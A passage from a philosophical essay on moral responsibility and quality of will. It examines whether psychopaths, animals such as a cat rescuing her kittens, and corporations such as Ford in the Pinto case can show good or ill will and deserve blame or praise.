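Other research supports part of the stereotype. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, the men with high psychopathy scores reported less concern for other people on a questionnaire. Some link of this kind is to be expected, because the checklist itself counts callousness towards the score. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits both in sharing other people's feelings and in identifying them. But *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* found that psychopathy scores made no difference to how well inmates could read emotions from people's eyes. At most, these findings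 suggest that people with the diagnosis feel less for others on average, not that they feel nothing.

The evidence about moral understanding is just as mixed. Psychologists often test it by asking whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it but that hitting isn't. In a small study of prisoners in 1995, James Blair found that psychopaths did not draw this distinction reliably. They tended to say that *no* rule could be waived, and Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed. To remove that incentive, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told offenders in a 2012 study that exactly half the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said. Offenders with high psychopathy scores then sorted the acts as well as the others did.

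Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that this version of the test asked what normal people would think, a question an anthropologist could answer correctly about a community whose morality he rejects. Levy adds that high scores on the emotional part of the checklist did predict worse performance. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathy impaired judgments about frightening others but hardly affected judgments about physically harming them.

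To avoid relying on what prisoners say, Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators measured reactions that take less than a second. A word like "murder" normally primes a negative response to whatever comes next. Among prisoners high in psychopathy this effect was weak or absent, although words for bad things with no moral significance still produced it. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them. This conclusion may be hasty, because he models the test on research into implicit bias, and we don't usually say that someone with egalitarian opinions and biased reflexes fails to understand equality.

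The idealised psychopath that philosophers discuss is also better at means-end reasoning than many real psychopaths. Levy cites a prisoner who hoped to work as a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect but had no qualifications for any of these jobs. Such people can plan a robbery, but they are notoriously bad at achieving longer-term goals. So a real person with the diagnosis may have more feeling and moral knowledge than the idealised psychopath but be much less competent. Arguments about the idealised psychopath apply to real people only as far as they resemble him.

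### The case for blaming him

T. M. Scanlon argued for blaming the psychopath. Someone who can't see why the injury his act would cause you counts against doing it still holds that it doesn't. That view is objectionable, and his inability to see otherwise doesn't make it less so.

Talbert (2008), in *Blame and Responsiveness to Moral Reasons*, defended the same conclusion by pointing to the judgments a psychopath can make. He can take his wish for a beer as a reason to rob the shop, and act on it. He can't judge that the cashier's moral standing is no reason to spare her, because he has no grasp of moral standing. But if he breaks her arm knowing that it will hurt, we can attribute to him the judgment, even if he makes it only implicitly, that her pain is no reason not to. On Talbert's view, acting on this judgment can express the kind of disrespect that makes blame appropriate.

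Talbert later compared two people who each knowingly injure you to get something they want. Neither stops to ask whether this is justified. One could have understood your complaint if the question had come up, while the other is a psychopath and could not. They know the same things about what they are doing and act for the same reasons. Talbert doubts that the ordinary wrongdoer's unused capacity to understand could make resentment appropriate toward her but not toward the psychopath.

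### The case for excusing him

Levy had already objected to Scanlon's argument in 2005. Borrowing a point from Gary Watson, he argued that nobody can flout a requirement, or ignore it in the relevant sense, without grasping it. If the psychopath doesn't understand what it is to owe someone a justification, he challenges the cashier's standing only in the sense that a tsunami does. He may be a bad person, but that doesn't make him blameworthy.

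Levy asks us to suppose that plants can be harmed in a way that gives us moral reasons not to tread on them. We don't know this, through no fault of our own, so we aren't blameworthy for walking on the grass. The example is less helpful than it looks, because our ignorance might be of two kinds. If we don't know that the grass is harmed, we are unlike the psychopath, who knows that the cashier is in pain. If we know that the grass is harmed but can't see why that matters, the cases are parallel, but then it is no longer obvious that we are blameless.

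R. Jay Wallace's fairness requirement leads to the same verdict for a different reason, which is that the psychopath lacks the general power to grasp moral reasons. One could accept this argument and still agree with Scanlon about what the robbery expresses.

Levy (2014) grants that psychopaths may know the moral rules, but argues that their acts have too little moral content to deserve full blame. An act's content, in his sense, is what the agent intends and the facts the agent is aware of and considers potentially relevant. Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave society who fails to help hunt down an escaped slave. The psychopath breaks what his neighbours take to be a moral rule, but does nothing blameworthy. Levy argues that breaking a genuine moral rule is no different from the psychopath's point of view, since he sees no more reason to follow that rule than the other.

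The situations are not quite identical, however, because the robber knows he is hurting someone. He doesn't think this matters much, which is what Scanlon and Talbert hold against him. Levy's example seems to show only that we can't blame the psychopath for defying morality *as such*.

Levy also argues that some psychopaths have only a thin idea of what a person is. A person has plans and projects that extend over time, and killing her does a distinctive harm by cutting them short. Understanding this requires the ability to project oneself vividly into the past and future, which Levy thinks some psychopaths are bad at. One of them said that the man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life". Such a killer can intend to cause pain, but he can't intend the harm that only a person can suffer, so Levy thinks his act is morally more like hurting an animal. Levy acknowledges that the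 argument depends on an account of personhood he doesn't defend, and that it may not apply to high-functioning psychopaths who plan well. The argument also leaves room for a good deal of blame, because torturing an animal for fun is blameworthy too.

Another objection concerns how a person came to lack moral understanding. On Scanlon's view, if brain damage changes someone's character, the new attitudes are attributable to him if the change is permanent and he doesn't reject them, but not if it is temporary. Levy imagines a neuroscientist who makes a man callous by removing brain tissue that she can later put back. On Scanlon's view, whether the man is blameworthy for what he does today then depends on whether she puts the tissue back tomorrow. A theorist who looks only at the man's present attitudes avoids this odd result, but has to blame him even if the change lasts only an afternoon.

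### Disrespect and lack of respect

Nelkin objects to Talbert that failing to respect someone is not the same as disrespecting her. She illustrates this with Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature whose only practical judgments are about what tastes good and how to get it. If it kills you, its behaviour implies that the lethal effects of eating you don't matter. But Watson thinks Psychlops is too simple to be malicious, though it can be ferocious. Nelkin doubts that psychopaths can show any more ill will than Psychlops, since they are equally unable to see other people's interests as reasons.

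Talbert replies that psychopaths have much more in common with us. They weigh many kinds of reasons, live among us as colleagues and relatives, and can reflectively endorse the pain they cause. They can even oppose your interests just because they are yours, which Psychlops can't do. This is a good reason to think that some psychopaths are malicious, but it applies less clearly to the man who broke the cashier's arm, who would have been just as happy if she had opened the till.

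Nelkin also argues by analogy with kindness. She imagines a creature with no moral understanding who likes beer, cigarettes, car chases and watching other people enjoy themselves. He may even like being the one who cheers them up. She doesn't think this makes him kind, because he does nothing for other people's sake. She infers that taking pleasure in other people's pain doesn't by itself make someone cruel. Talbert suspects that the seedy details influence our reaction. If the man enjoyed opera and helping others to flourish, we might well find him amiable and feel something like gratitude. We don't withdraw our thanks when a stranger says that helping was a pleasure, even if we believe him.

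Nelkin says that real indifference involves being aware of something and still not caring. Talbert's most effective reply is that many ordinary wrongdoers don't fit this description, because they have the *capacity* to understand that they are doing wrong but don't use it. If contempt for morality requires actual understanding, these people don't show contempt either, and we would have to excuse far more people than psychopaths. If contempt doesn't require it, Nelkin needs another reason to excuse the psychopath.

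Wallace's fairness requirement may explain why the unused capacity matters. On his view, we can reasonably expect better of someone who has the capacity, whether or not it changes what the act expresses. So Talbert's reply is strong against the claim that the psychopath shows no ill will, but much weaker against the claim that it is unfair to hold him to moral demands.

### Cruel but not accountable

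In a 2011 paper, Watson argues that psychopaths can be genuinely cruel but are not accountable for their cruelty. They can reflect in complex ways, and their actions show what they are like. But holding someone accountable means addressing a demand to them, which makes sense only if they can recognise others as entitled to make demands. Watson thinks psychopaths cannot do this. He also thinks resentment includes such a demand, even if the injured person never expresses it.

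David Shoemaker also attributes cruelty to psychopaths without holding them accountable, but he explains the exemption by their lack of empathy. The robber can tell you that the cashier was in pain, but he can't take up her point of view, as someone angry with him would demand. If the 2025 review of empathy research is right, Shoemaker's exemption applies to fewer people with the diagnosis than he supposed. Sinnott-Armstrong also accepts attributability but denies accountability, and he concludes that courts should find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them securely for treatment.

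Talbert needn't accept Watson's account of resentment. He suggests that resentment may involve only the thought that someone has deliberately and unjustifiably treated you in a way you didn't deserve. The cashier can correctly think this of the robber. If resentment also involves a thought about the wrongdoer's moral capacities, Talbert says a closely related emotion would still be appropriate. This fallback makes the dispute look partly verbal, since Watson could accept a hostile emotion that involves no demand.

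Elinor Mason distinguishes ordinary blame from a detached kind. Ordinary blame, she explains in *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits* (2024), requires us to be able to tell a wrongdoer that, even if he didn't know better, he *should* have. This is true of most people who act in moral ignorance. An otherwise wonderful aunt who is a bit homophobic already accepts enough of morality that she could reach a better view if she tried harder. But someone brought up without any glimpse of true morality could not reach such a view alone, and we can blame him only in a detached way. Mason's examples include Susan Wolf's character JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, brings him up to share his values.

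Mason thinks that agents must pass a threshold to belong to the moral community, and she considers Huck a borderline case. The idealised psychopath would fall well below the threshold. JoJo could join the community after a lot of education, but the psychopath, by stipulation, could never see the point of it. Ordinary blame would therefore be inappropriate, though detached blame would still be appropriate. Real people diagnosed with psychopathy are harder to classify, because Mason says little about where the threshold lies and it isn't clear that knowing how others use the word "wrong" is enough to pass it.

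### What he lacks on each account

On the desire-based account, the robber clearly lacks good will because he has no intrinsic desire that the cashier be spared pain. This lack helps explain why he breaks her arm, and that is enough to make him blameworthy. He has ill will only if he also wants her to suffer for its own sake. A psychopath who hurts people for fun may meet this condition, but one who hurts them for beer money doesn't, so the robber is more accurately described as callous than cruel.

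The missing capacity for moral judgment makes no difference here, or could even increase the blame. Levy follows Nomy Arpaly in tying the moral content of an act to the reasons for which the agent acts, and he assigns the lowest grade to someone who doesn't register moral reasons at all. He infers that such a person deserves little blame. But if blame depends on how little good will an act reveals, someone who is completely unmoved by another's pain deserves more blame than someone who is moved by it but acts anyway.

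The verdict on Nelkin's cheerful creature is different too. If he wants other people to be happy only because it is fun to watch, he has no good will. If he wants their happiness for its own sake, and enjoys it for that reason, he has partial good will (assuming that happiness is part of what morality is about) and could deserve praise without any moral understanding. Nelkin's description fits either case.

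On judgment-based accounts, responsibility depends on the general capacity to treat things as reasons, and the psychopath has that capacity. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Talbert can therefore blame him in the full sense. He would be exempt from such blame only if showing disregard required moral understanding, which they deny.

Care-based accounts give feeling a larger role, but someone who lacks empathy can still care about some things. The robber may care about his own comfort or reputation, and his conduct can express those cares as well as his lack of concern for the cashier. On Shoemaker's view, empathy is essential only for accountability. John Deigh gives guilt a similar role. According to the review of *Being Amoral* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Deigh thinks that we must be liable to feel guilt to understand ourselves as bound to others by reciprocal obligations, and that psychopaths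 therefore lack the capacity for moral judgment.

Chandra Sripada's wider notion of care may give a more lenient verdict on the man who planned to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect. If he lives almost entirely in the present, he may have few of the lasting commitments that such caring involves. His impulsive acts would then express less of a self than the same acts by someone with settled aims, and his poor grasp of the future would matter more to the verdict than his lack of empathy.

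The desire-based account has its own difficulty: it may make an absence of good will too easy to establish. Like the psychopath, Psychlops has no intrinsic desire that people be spared pain, and this helps explain why it eats them. Unlike a tsunami, it does act on desires. Talbert can point to the psychopath's wider powers of reasoning, but these don't change which desires he lacks. A defender of the account might say that a lack of good will counts against an agent only if the agent has the concepts that good will requires. It would then count against the robber, who understands what suffering is and doesn't mind causing it, but not against Psychlops, which understands only what tastes good.

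## Animals and small children: concern without moral concepts

Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, tell the stories of two mothers who saved their young from fires, and mention only afterwards that one of them, Scarlett, was a cat. The other, a woman called Angel, woke one night to the smell of smoke and got two of her children out of the house. She went back into the flames for the third and saved her, but suffered third-degree burns over most of her body. Scarlett ran into a burning building for all five of her kittens. By the time they were safe, her eyelids were so burned that she could not open her eyes, but the fire crew saw her checking on the kittens before she collapsed.

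Unlike the psychopath, who knows the moral rules but doesn't care what happens to other people, Scarlett knows no moral rules but seems to care a great deal about her kittens. Borchert and Dewey say that nearly every philosopher in the Western tradition would praise Angel but not Scarlett. They think refusing to praise Scarlett needs a defence, at least from anyone who admires Huck Finn. Arpaly and Markovits think Huck deserves praise because he acts for the reasons that make his act right, and Scarlett seems to do the same. Going back was right because it saved the kittens from harm, and the danger to them is part of why she went.

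To exclude the cat, one would have to add a condition that people meet and cats don't. Borchert and Dewey reject the requirement that the agent think her act is right, because Huck thinks his is wrong. They also reject the requirement that she approve, on reflection, of whatever in her mind produced the act. Huck doesn't approve of it, and few people have ever considered whether they do.

Arpaly excludes animals because she thinks they lack the necessary concepts. In her view, a dog can't grasp or even track increasing utility, respect for persons or friendship, so calling it vicious would be like calling it a philistine for being unmoved by Mahler. Borchert and Dewey answer that dogs seem to track something close to friendship, since they protect their own households more than strangers. Their stronger reply is that pain matters morally too, and it is hard to deny that a cat can track pain.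 They think having fewer concepts limits what an animal can deserve praise for, but doesn't stop it from deserving any.

The story proves little, because nobody saw what Scarlett did inside the building. Borchert and Dewey acknowledge this and use the story only as an illustration. They dismiss the suggestion that she acted on instinct, because instinctive behaviour, as classically defined, consists of stereotyped movements produced by inherited machinery, whereas Scarlett was coping with a situation she had never met. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that her behaviour was flexible. A cat could be just as resourceful in pursuit of a simpler goal, such as having her kittens back beside her.

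### Rowlands's moral subjects

Mark Rowlands takes the middle position that some animals act for moral reasons but are not responsible for what they do. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, traces the usual classification to Tom Regan. Regan distinguished moral agents, who have obligations, from those who are only moral patients, to whom others have obligations. Rowlands adds a third category, moral subjects, who don't deserve praise or blame but whose motives we can evaluate morally.

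One of Rowlands's examples, from an essay on the website IAI, involves two dogs in Chile. A car had knocked one of them unconscious on a busy highway, and the other wove through the traffic and dragged its companion to the side of the road. Rowlands claims that the dog had an emotion with moral content, not that it thought "this is bad". *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon 2024) explains that an emotion has moral content if some moral claim must be true for the emotion not to be misguided. If the dog's distress was not misguided, then what had happened to its companion was bad, and the dog responded to a moral fact it could not have stated. Rowlands also requires that the response come from a reliable sensitivity to such facts, so a lucky coincidence doesn't count.

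Rowlands rejects the explanation many philosophers would give, that the dog isn't responsible because it can't reflect on its motives and so has no control over them. He contrasts Myshkin, who acts on kind feelings without examining them, with Marlow, who assesses his motives against moral principles. Reflection doesn't by itself give Marlow control, because he may have no more control over his assessments than Myshkin has over his feelings, and a further layer of reflection would raise the same problem. Rowlands concludes that moral agents differ from moral subjects in what they understand.

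In *Animal Morality*, Schrynemakers (2022) uses this argument against him. If Marlow has no more control over his assessments than Myshkin has over his feelings, it is unclear why understanding should make Marlow responsible. She prefers the view that people and dogs share a basic power to choose, which dogs exercise unconsciously, and that only people can choose among reasons they are aware of. This avoids the difficulty, but it depends on the controversial theory that an agent can start an action without earlier events making it inevitable.

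The rescue in Chile also has a simpler explanation. The dog may have wanted its companion to get up and come along, and pulled because the companion didn't move. This would explain its persistence and the risk it took. It would also fit the fact that the other dog was unconscious, and so was probably showing no distress to respond to. Borchert and Dewey are impressed that the dog dragged its companion right off the road rather than to a quieter lane, which they describe as maximising the injured dog's expected utility. But a dog that just wanted its companion back would have done the same. They also argue that behaviour always fits countless explanations, and that we should prefer those that make sense of it in terms of reasons, as we do with people. Both explanations of the rescue do that, so the principle doesn't help us choose.

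### Delon's dilemma

Suppose that Rowlands is right about the dog. Delon argues that his middle position is still unstable if responsibility depends on quality of will. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is responsible for an action that expresses good will, ill will or indifference.
2. Good will is concern for what in fact makes actions right. The agent need not think of it as right, or reflect on it at all.
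3. Some animals have emotions that reliably respond to what makes actions right, and they act on those emotions.
4. So some animals act from good will and are responsible for what they do.

Rowlands supplies the third step, and cases like Huck's support the second. Delon calls accepting the conclusion the liberal horn of the dilemma. One could avoid it by insisting that good will or responsibility takes more understanding than animals have. But Delon doesn't see why the standard for acting on moral reasons should stay low if the standard for responsibility goes up. On this other, conservative horn, animals are not responsible, but calling their behaviour moral means much less than it seemed to.

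Rowlands could reject the first step, and Delon grants that his own argument depends on it. The best support for rejecting it is a case in which someone has plainly evil motives but isn't responsible. Rowlands offers Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, who were ten years old when they abducted, tortured and murdered a small boy in England in 1993. Delon replies that if their motives were evil, a quality-of-will theorist should say that they were at least somewhat responsible. He also points out that a court convicted them, and he adds that we evaluate children's motives partly to bring them up as members of the moral community. We have no such purpose with wild animals, so what we say about the boys may not apply to them.

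The liberal horn also has drawbacks. Rowlands and others describe an elephant called Grace who tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and became distressed when she couldn't. If Grace deserves credit, an elephant that walked past might deserve blame. Chimpanzees sometimes kill infants of their own species, and orcas torment baby seals. Delon worries about how people would treat such animals if they came to regard them as wicked. He cites research by Jared Piazza and colleagues, who found that people grant less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, however sentient or intelligent the animals are. Wolves and coyotes are already unpopular. These are reasons to be careful about spreading the belief that animals are responsible, but they don't bear on whether it is true.

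One objection to the conservative horn is that it gives up most of what made moral subjects interesting. Another is that much of what people do is habitual, emotional and unreflective, so a standard high enough to exclude every elephant may also excuse much human conduct.

Delon considers several ways out of the dilemma. One relies on Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin's view that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise doesn't, so animals could deserve praise but never blame. Rowlands can't use this view because he denies that moral evaluation depends on control. Another is to say that animals are responsible only to a very small degree. Delon doubts that people can grade their reactions so finely, and if an animal's good will is that slight, its motives are shallower than Rowlands claims. A third is to stop calling the behaviour moral. There is evidence that chimpanzees follow norms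 of reciprocity and care, and we could admire this as a non-moral excellence, but that concedes most of the conservative horn.

Some philosophers hold instead that animals are accountable only to each other. Dogs and their relatives have signals for starting play and rules for keeping it friendly, and adults that break the rules are punished or find it harder to get partners. Dorna Behdadi thinks these exchanges are similar enough to demanding and giving explanations to count as a practice of responsibility. Simoneau-Gilbert similarly argues that an animal's anger can express an expectation about how others ought to treat it. She discusses the objection that the angry animal may only have expected something different to happen.

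Delon thinks the most promising solution is to hold that an animal's conduct can be attributable to it even though the animal is not accountable for it. He says he first regarded such distinctions as ad hoc but ended up inclined to accept them.

### Wanting suffering to end

Delon's second step leaves out Arpaly and Schroeder's requirement that the desire be correctly conceptualized. On their view, if relieving suffering is part of what morality requires, the agent must want to relieve *suffering*. A dog that fusses over a hurt companion may want to relieve the companion's suffering, or it may only want the whimpering to stop.

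We can tell these desires apart, in principle, by what would satisfy them. If the dog settles down as soon as you lead it out of earshot, it wanted quiet. If it strains to get back, its desire is about its companion, but it may only want the companion to behave normally. To find out whether it cares about the pain itself, we would have to see what it does when the companion falls silent but is clearly still hurt, or makes the same noise in play.

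Very little of the evidence distinguishes between explanations this clearly. In 1964, Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris gave rhesus monkeys a device that delivered food but also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys stopped using it to get food; one went without food for five days and another for twelve. They obviously minded something very much, but a monkey that couldn't bear to watch the other's reaction would also have left the device alone.

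Simoneau-Gilbert thinks that even this simpler response has moral significance. On her view, an animal that catches another's distress, and is distressed about the other animal, has access to the badness of the other's suffering because sharing it feels bad. She thinks this requires neither the concept of badness nor an altruistic motive. Even if she is right, such access isn't yet good will on the desire-based account, since the animal might feel how bad the other's pain is and want only to be rid of its own share.

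Borchert and Dewey claim that Scarlett tracks pain, but this also falls short of what Arpaly and Schroeder require. In *Moral Agency*, Nailer (2022) imagines a thermostat attached to an egg, which registers the temperature of the chick inside and keeps it warm. The thermostat tracks something that matters to the chick, but nobody would credit it with concern. According to Nailer, this is because it represents temperature and not welfare. As Borchert and Dewey point out, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory holds that intrinsic desires belong to an unconscious learning system, and people are not the only animals that have one. This is a good reason to think that Scarlett, unlike the thermostat, wants things for their own sake, but it doesn't settle whether one of those things is that her kittens not suffer.

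The concept an animal needs for good will may not be very demanding. The animal doesn't need the concept of moral rightness or the ability to define suffering, which few people have either. But whether animals can have good will also depends on which moral theory is true. If relieving suffering is a basic duty, an animal with a simple concept of suffering could have partial good will. If morality consists entirely of respect for persons, hardly any animal could. It may also matter how general the desire is. Scarlett might care only about her own kittens' pain, whereas Grace tried to help an elephant from another family.

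### Toddlers, apes and mirrors

Nailer tries to say which creatures have the necessary concepts, although he prefers to speak of what they can represent. Building on Arpaly's account, he argues that the basic kind of moral agency requires the ability to have desires about other individuals' mental states. On this view, a bird that wants to feed her chicks but has no desire about their hunger or comfort deserves no praise for feeding them, while someone who wants to relieve their hunger does. He argues that concern for autonomy and fairness also refers to mental states, so the requirement doesn't presuppose that only welfare matters.

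Nobody can see another's pain, so Nailer thinks that to represent it, a creature must be able to hold a second model of a situation alongside its model of how things actually are, and use information from one in the other. The psychologist Josef Perner calls this secondary representation. Children usually show signs of it between 12 and 18 months, when they start to pretend, for instance by talking into a banana as if it were a phone.

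The evidence about animals comes mostly from mirror tests. In a study published in 1970, Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees and two species of monkey 10 to 14 days to get used to a mirror. He then anaesthetised them and put red marks on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. When they woke, the chimpanzees touched the marks and inspected their fingers, but the monkeys didn't. Children typically pass this test at 18 to 21 months. Nailer cites a 2017 review that credits all the great apes with recognising themselves, and reports that bottlenose dolphins and Asian elephants have passed modified versions. He tentatively concludes that basic moral agency begins at around 18 months in people and may exist in these few other species. He thinks that two of the animals Rowlands describes may have acted from compassion: an elephant who tried to help a dying relative to stand, and a gorilla who carried an unconscious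 boy to safety. He thinks that another of Rowlands's examples, a golden retriever who defended a boy from a cougar, probably did not act from compassion.

Nailer reserves a more demanding kind of agency, guiding one's conduct by moral reasons, for people older than about three and a half, which is around when children begin to understand that someone can have a false belief. In the standard test, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it while he is out. Younger children say he will look for it where she moved it. Arpaly told Nailer that children become moral agents at about the time they learn to use the phrase "it's not fair" correctly. Nailer agrees that caring about fairness comes late, but thinks a toddler can want her parents to be happy well before that.

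Touching a mark on your forehead when you see it in a mirror suggests that you can connect your body with its reflection, but not that you want anyone else's pain to stop. Nailer says we need more research to know whether toddlers have such motives. Failing the mirror test also shows little about a dog, which relies more on smell than on sight. The later milestone is disputed too. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when someone searched in a place that didn't match her false belief, as if this surprised them. According to a 2019 meta-analysis that Nailer cites, larger studies of this kind have found much weaker effects. The age of 18 months and the list of species are therefore best treated as guesses about when good will becomes possible and which animals might have it.

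### Verdicts from feeling and from judgment

Scarlett can fare better on care-based accounts. On Shoemaker's version, caring about her kittens requires only a disposition to feel distress when they are in danger and relief when they are safe. Sripada uses "caring" for a wider set of attitudes, and a cat could have at most some of them. Delon suggests that some animals might show good will in Shoemaker's sense of regard for others, because they can see a companion as being in distress. That would not be enough for accountability, because a cat that has scratched you can't take up your point of view, though a toddler who has hit you may be just beginning to.

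Judgment-based accounts are harder to apply. If it is enough to *treat* something as a reason, consciously or not, Scarlett seems to treat the danger to her kittens as a reason to go back inside. But Angela Smith ties responsibility to answerability, and it makes no sense to ask a cat for a justification. Gary Watson excludes animals even from evaluations of character, which he thinks presuppose a capacity to adopt and pursue ends. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini agree, because they think a dog can't intend to hurt anyone or show a lack of moral concern.

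Delon replies that chimpanzees, orcas and dolphins do seem to hurt each other intentionally. He also finds it odd that Fischer and Tognazzini allow a psychopath's conduct to reflect on him morally, although moral reasons don't move him, but deny this of an animal that is moved by such reasons. Someone who locates the will in judgment can accept this, since the psychopath makes judgments about what to do and the animal may not. But on a care-based account, the animal looks like the better candidate for praise, so the two accounts begin to disagree about Scarlett's case, as they did not about Huck's.

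### Kindness and cruelty without accountability

Many people find it absurd to hold animals responsible. Rowlands appeals to this feeling when he recalls that courts used to try animals for crimes and execute them. Borchert and Dewey reply that we can think Scarlett is praiseworthy without bringing back such trials. Whether anyone should praise, blame or punish an animal is a separate question from whether Scarlett deserves admiration, and it depends on our relationship with the animal and on what the response would achieve. They add that people who hear about Scarlett admire her automatically, so the philosophers who call this a mistake are the ones proposing a radical change.

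This removes most of the discomfort about praise, since we can call Scarlett devoted without supposing that she owes anyone an explanation. It works less well for blame. Borchert and Dewey discuss a lion that takes over a pride and kills his rival's cubs. They think a negative attitude towards this may be fitting, but that it is often unclear whether a wild animal has done anything wrong, since a wolf that spared every deer would starve. That may excuse the wolf, but it is less convincing for orcas that torment seals, if they do so for amusement.

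The desire-based account makes the problem worse because it counts a mere absence of good will against an agent. The lion presumably has no intrinsic desire that the cubs be spared. One could say that he escapes blame because he could not easily have had that desire, or because, like Psychlops, he lacks the concepts that good will requires. But the second reason doesn't excuse a chimpanzee that kills an infant, if Nailer is right that chimpanzees can represent what others feel. Much like the robber who broke the cashier's arm, such a chimpanzee would be callous, and possibly cruel, but not accountable.

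The discomfort therefore remains for the animals most plausibly described as kind, because anyone who credits the gorilla with real concern for the boy has to allow that another gorilla with the same abilities could be callous. Delon's remaining worry is that people easily go from judging a creature's character to holding it accountable, especially when the norms are unclear, as they are for animals. That is a good reason not to casually call chimpanzees cruel in front of people who might harm them, but it doesn't show that no chimpanzee is cruel.

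## Corporations: good and ill will without feelings

Scarlett may have cared about her kittens without having any moral concepts. A corporation can publish a code of ethics and hire lawyers to interpret it, but as far as anyone knows it feels nothing. If a corporation can still show good or ill will, then good or ill will doesn't require feelings.

Ford's handling of the Pinto, a small car it launched in 1970, is a well-documented case of a company weighing a known danger against the cost of fixing it. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it. The fire killed the driver, Lily Gray, and badly burned her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld damages against Ford. The court pointed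 to evidence that senior managers knew from crash tests that the tank could rupture at low speeds and knew it could be fixed cheaply, but went ahead with the design to save money. One set of changes, costing $15.30 a car, would have made the tank safe in rear-end collisions at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

The most famous document in the case is a 1973 Ford memo. As the legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991, Ford wrote it for the federal regulator, and it was about fires after rollovers in American cars generally. Ford's analysts estimated that an $11 modification to 12.5 million vehicles would cost about $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. At $200,000 for a death, $67,000 for a burn and $700 for a vehicle, the benefit came to only about $49.5 million. The memo is less damning than its reputation because it doesn't show how Ford decided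 about the Pinto's tank, but it does show how a company can treat a danger to people as one figure in a calculation.

Dennis Gioia coordinated recalls at Ford in the 1970s and voted with his colleagues against recalling the Pinto. In a 1992 article he wrote that the decision had seemed routine to him at the time, and that he only later came to think Ford had a duty to recall the car. He had learned at work to look for frequent failures with an identifiable cause, and a few burnt-out Pintos didn't fit that pattern. If he is right, the people in that office need not have been indifferent to anyone's death, and any indifference may have lain in the routine they followed.

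### How a group can disagree with its members

Philosophers who think that a company can have a will of its own usually rely on a functionalist view of agency. In *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, Piovarchy (2023) explains that an agent on this view needs states that represent the world, states that motivate it, the ability to act on both, and a minimum of consistency, whether these come from neurons or committees.

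Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known version in their book *Group Agency* (2011). One of Pettit's examples concerns workers who own their firm and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks. They agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Three of them vote as follows:

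| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm asks its members only for their conclusions, it will unanimously reject the device. But then it will be on record as believing that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the firm can bear the cost, while refusing to buy the device. To avoid contradicting itself, the firm can instead vote on the three premises and accept whatever follows. It will then buy the device although every member thinks it shouldn't. List and Pettit infer that, to stay consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most or even all of its members reject.

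The gap can be wider in a large company. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, imagine a chemical manufacturer called Acme, which is committed to making a profit and, less firmly, to protecting the environment. Acme's directors might all privately be keen environmentalists. When they vote, however, they are supposed to reason from Acme's commitments rather than their own, so they may well drop the environmental commitment once it becomes too expensive. Björnsson and Hess conclude that Acme's commitments function as beliefs, desires and intentions, and that they fit together into a single point of view that belongs to Acme.

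However, according to Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, economists often treat a company as a set of contracts between individuals, so that talk of what it wants is only shorthand. The voting example doesn't refute this view, because the firm's conclusion still follows from the members' votes and a rule they adopted. But it does show that asking the members whether they want to do something isn't enough to find out whether the firm will do it.

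Altner believes in group agents but thinks the usual theories of them are incomplete. Defenders of these theories accept Strawson's view of responsibility, which commits them to groups having a good or ill will, but they rarely say what that will consists of. He thinks an adequate theory should distinguish a group's own action from a rogue member's use of the group for his own ends. If one Ford engineer had falsified the crash tests to earn a bonus, the ill will would have been his. The evidence in the Grimshaw case suggests that the decision was Ford's own, because senior managers made it in the ordinary course of designing a car.

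### Pettit's conditions

In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Pettit set out three conditions for holding an agent responsible for a choice:

- **Value relevance.** The choice involves the possibility of doing something good or bad, right or wrong.
- **Value judgment.** The agent has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options.
- **Value sensitivity.** The agent has the control it needs to act on that judgment.

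An agent that entirely lacks the capacity for judgment or control is exempt, while one that has it only in part may have an excuse. On the evidence in the Grimshaw case, Ford meets all three conditions, because lives were at stake, its own tests had revealed the danger, and it could have changed the design.

The third condition is the most disputed, since employees carry out everything that a company does. Pettit compares a company's control over them to boiling water in a closed flask. One cluster of molecules cracks the glass, but because the water is boiling, another would have cracked it if that one hadn't. Similarly, a company's policies and division of labour ensure that if one employee doesn't do a job, somebody else will. In *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, Szigeti objects that responsibility requires causal control, and that on Pettit's picture the policy doesn't itself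 cause anything. He thinks a collectivist can make sense of causal control by a group, but only by giving up the idea that the company and its employees can both be responsible for the same thing.

Szigeti's objection also matters for quality of will, because an action can't manifest a company's will unless that will makes some difference to what happens. Gioia's story suggests that a company's will can make a difference. The recall criteria seem to have affected how he voted, and they might have affected anyone else in his job in the same way.

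### Whether a company can feel guilty

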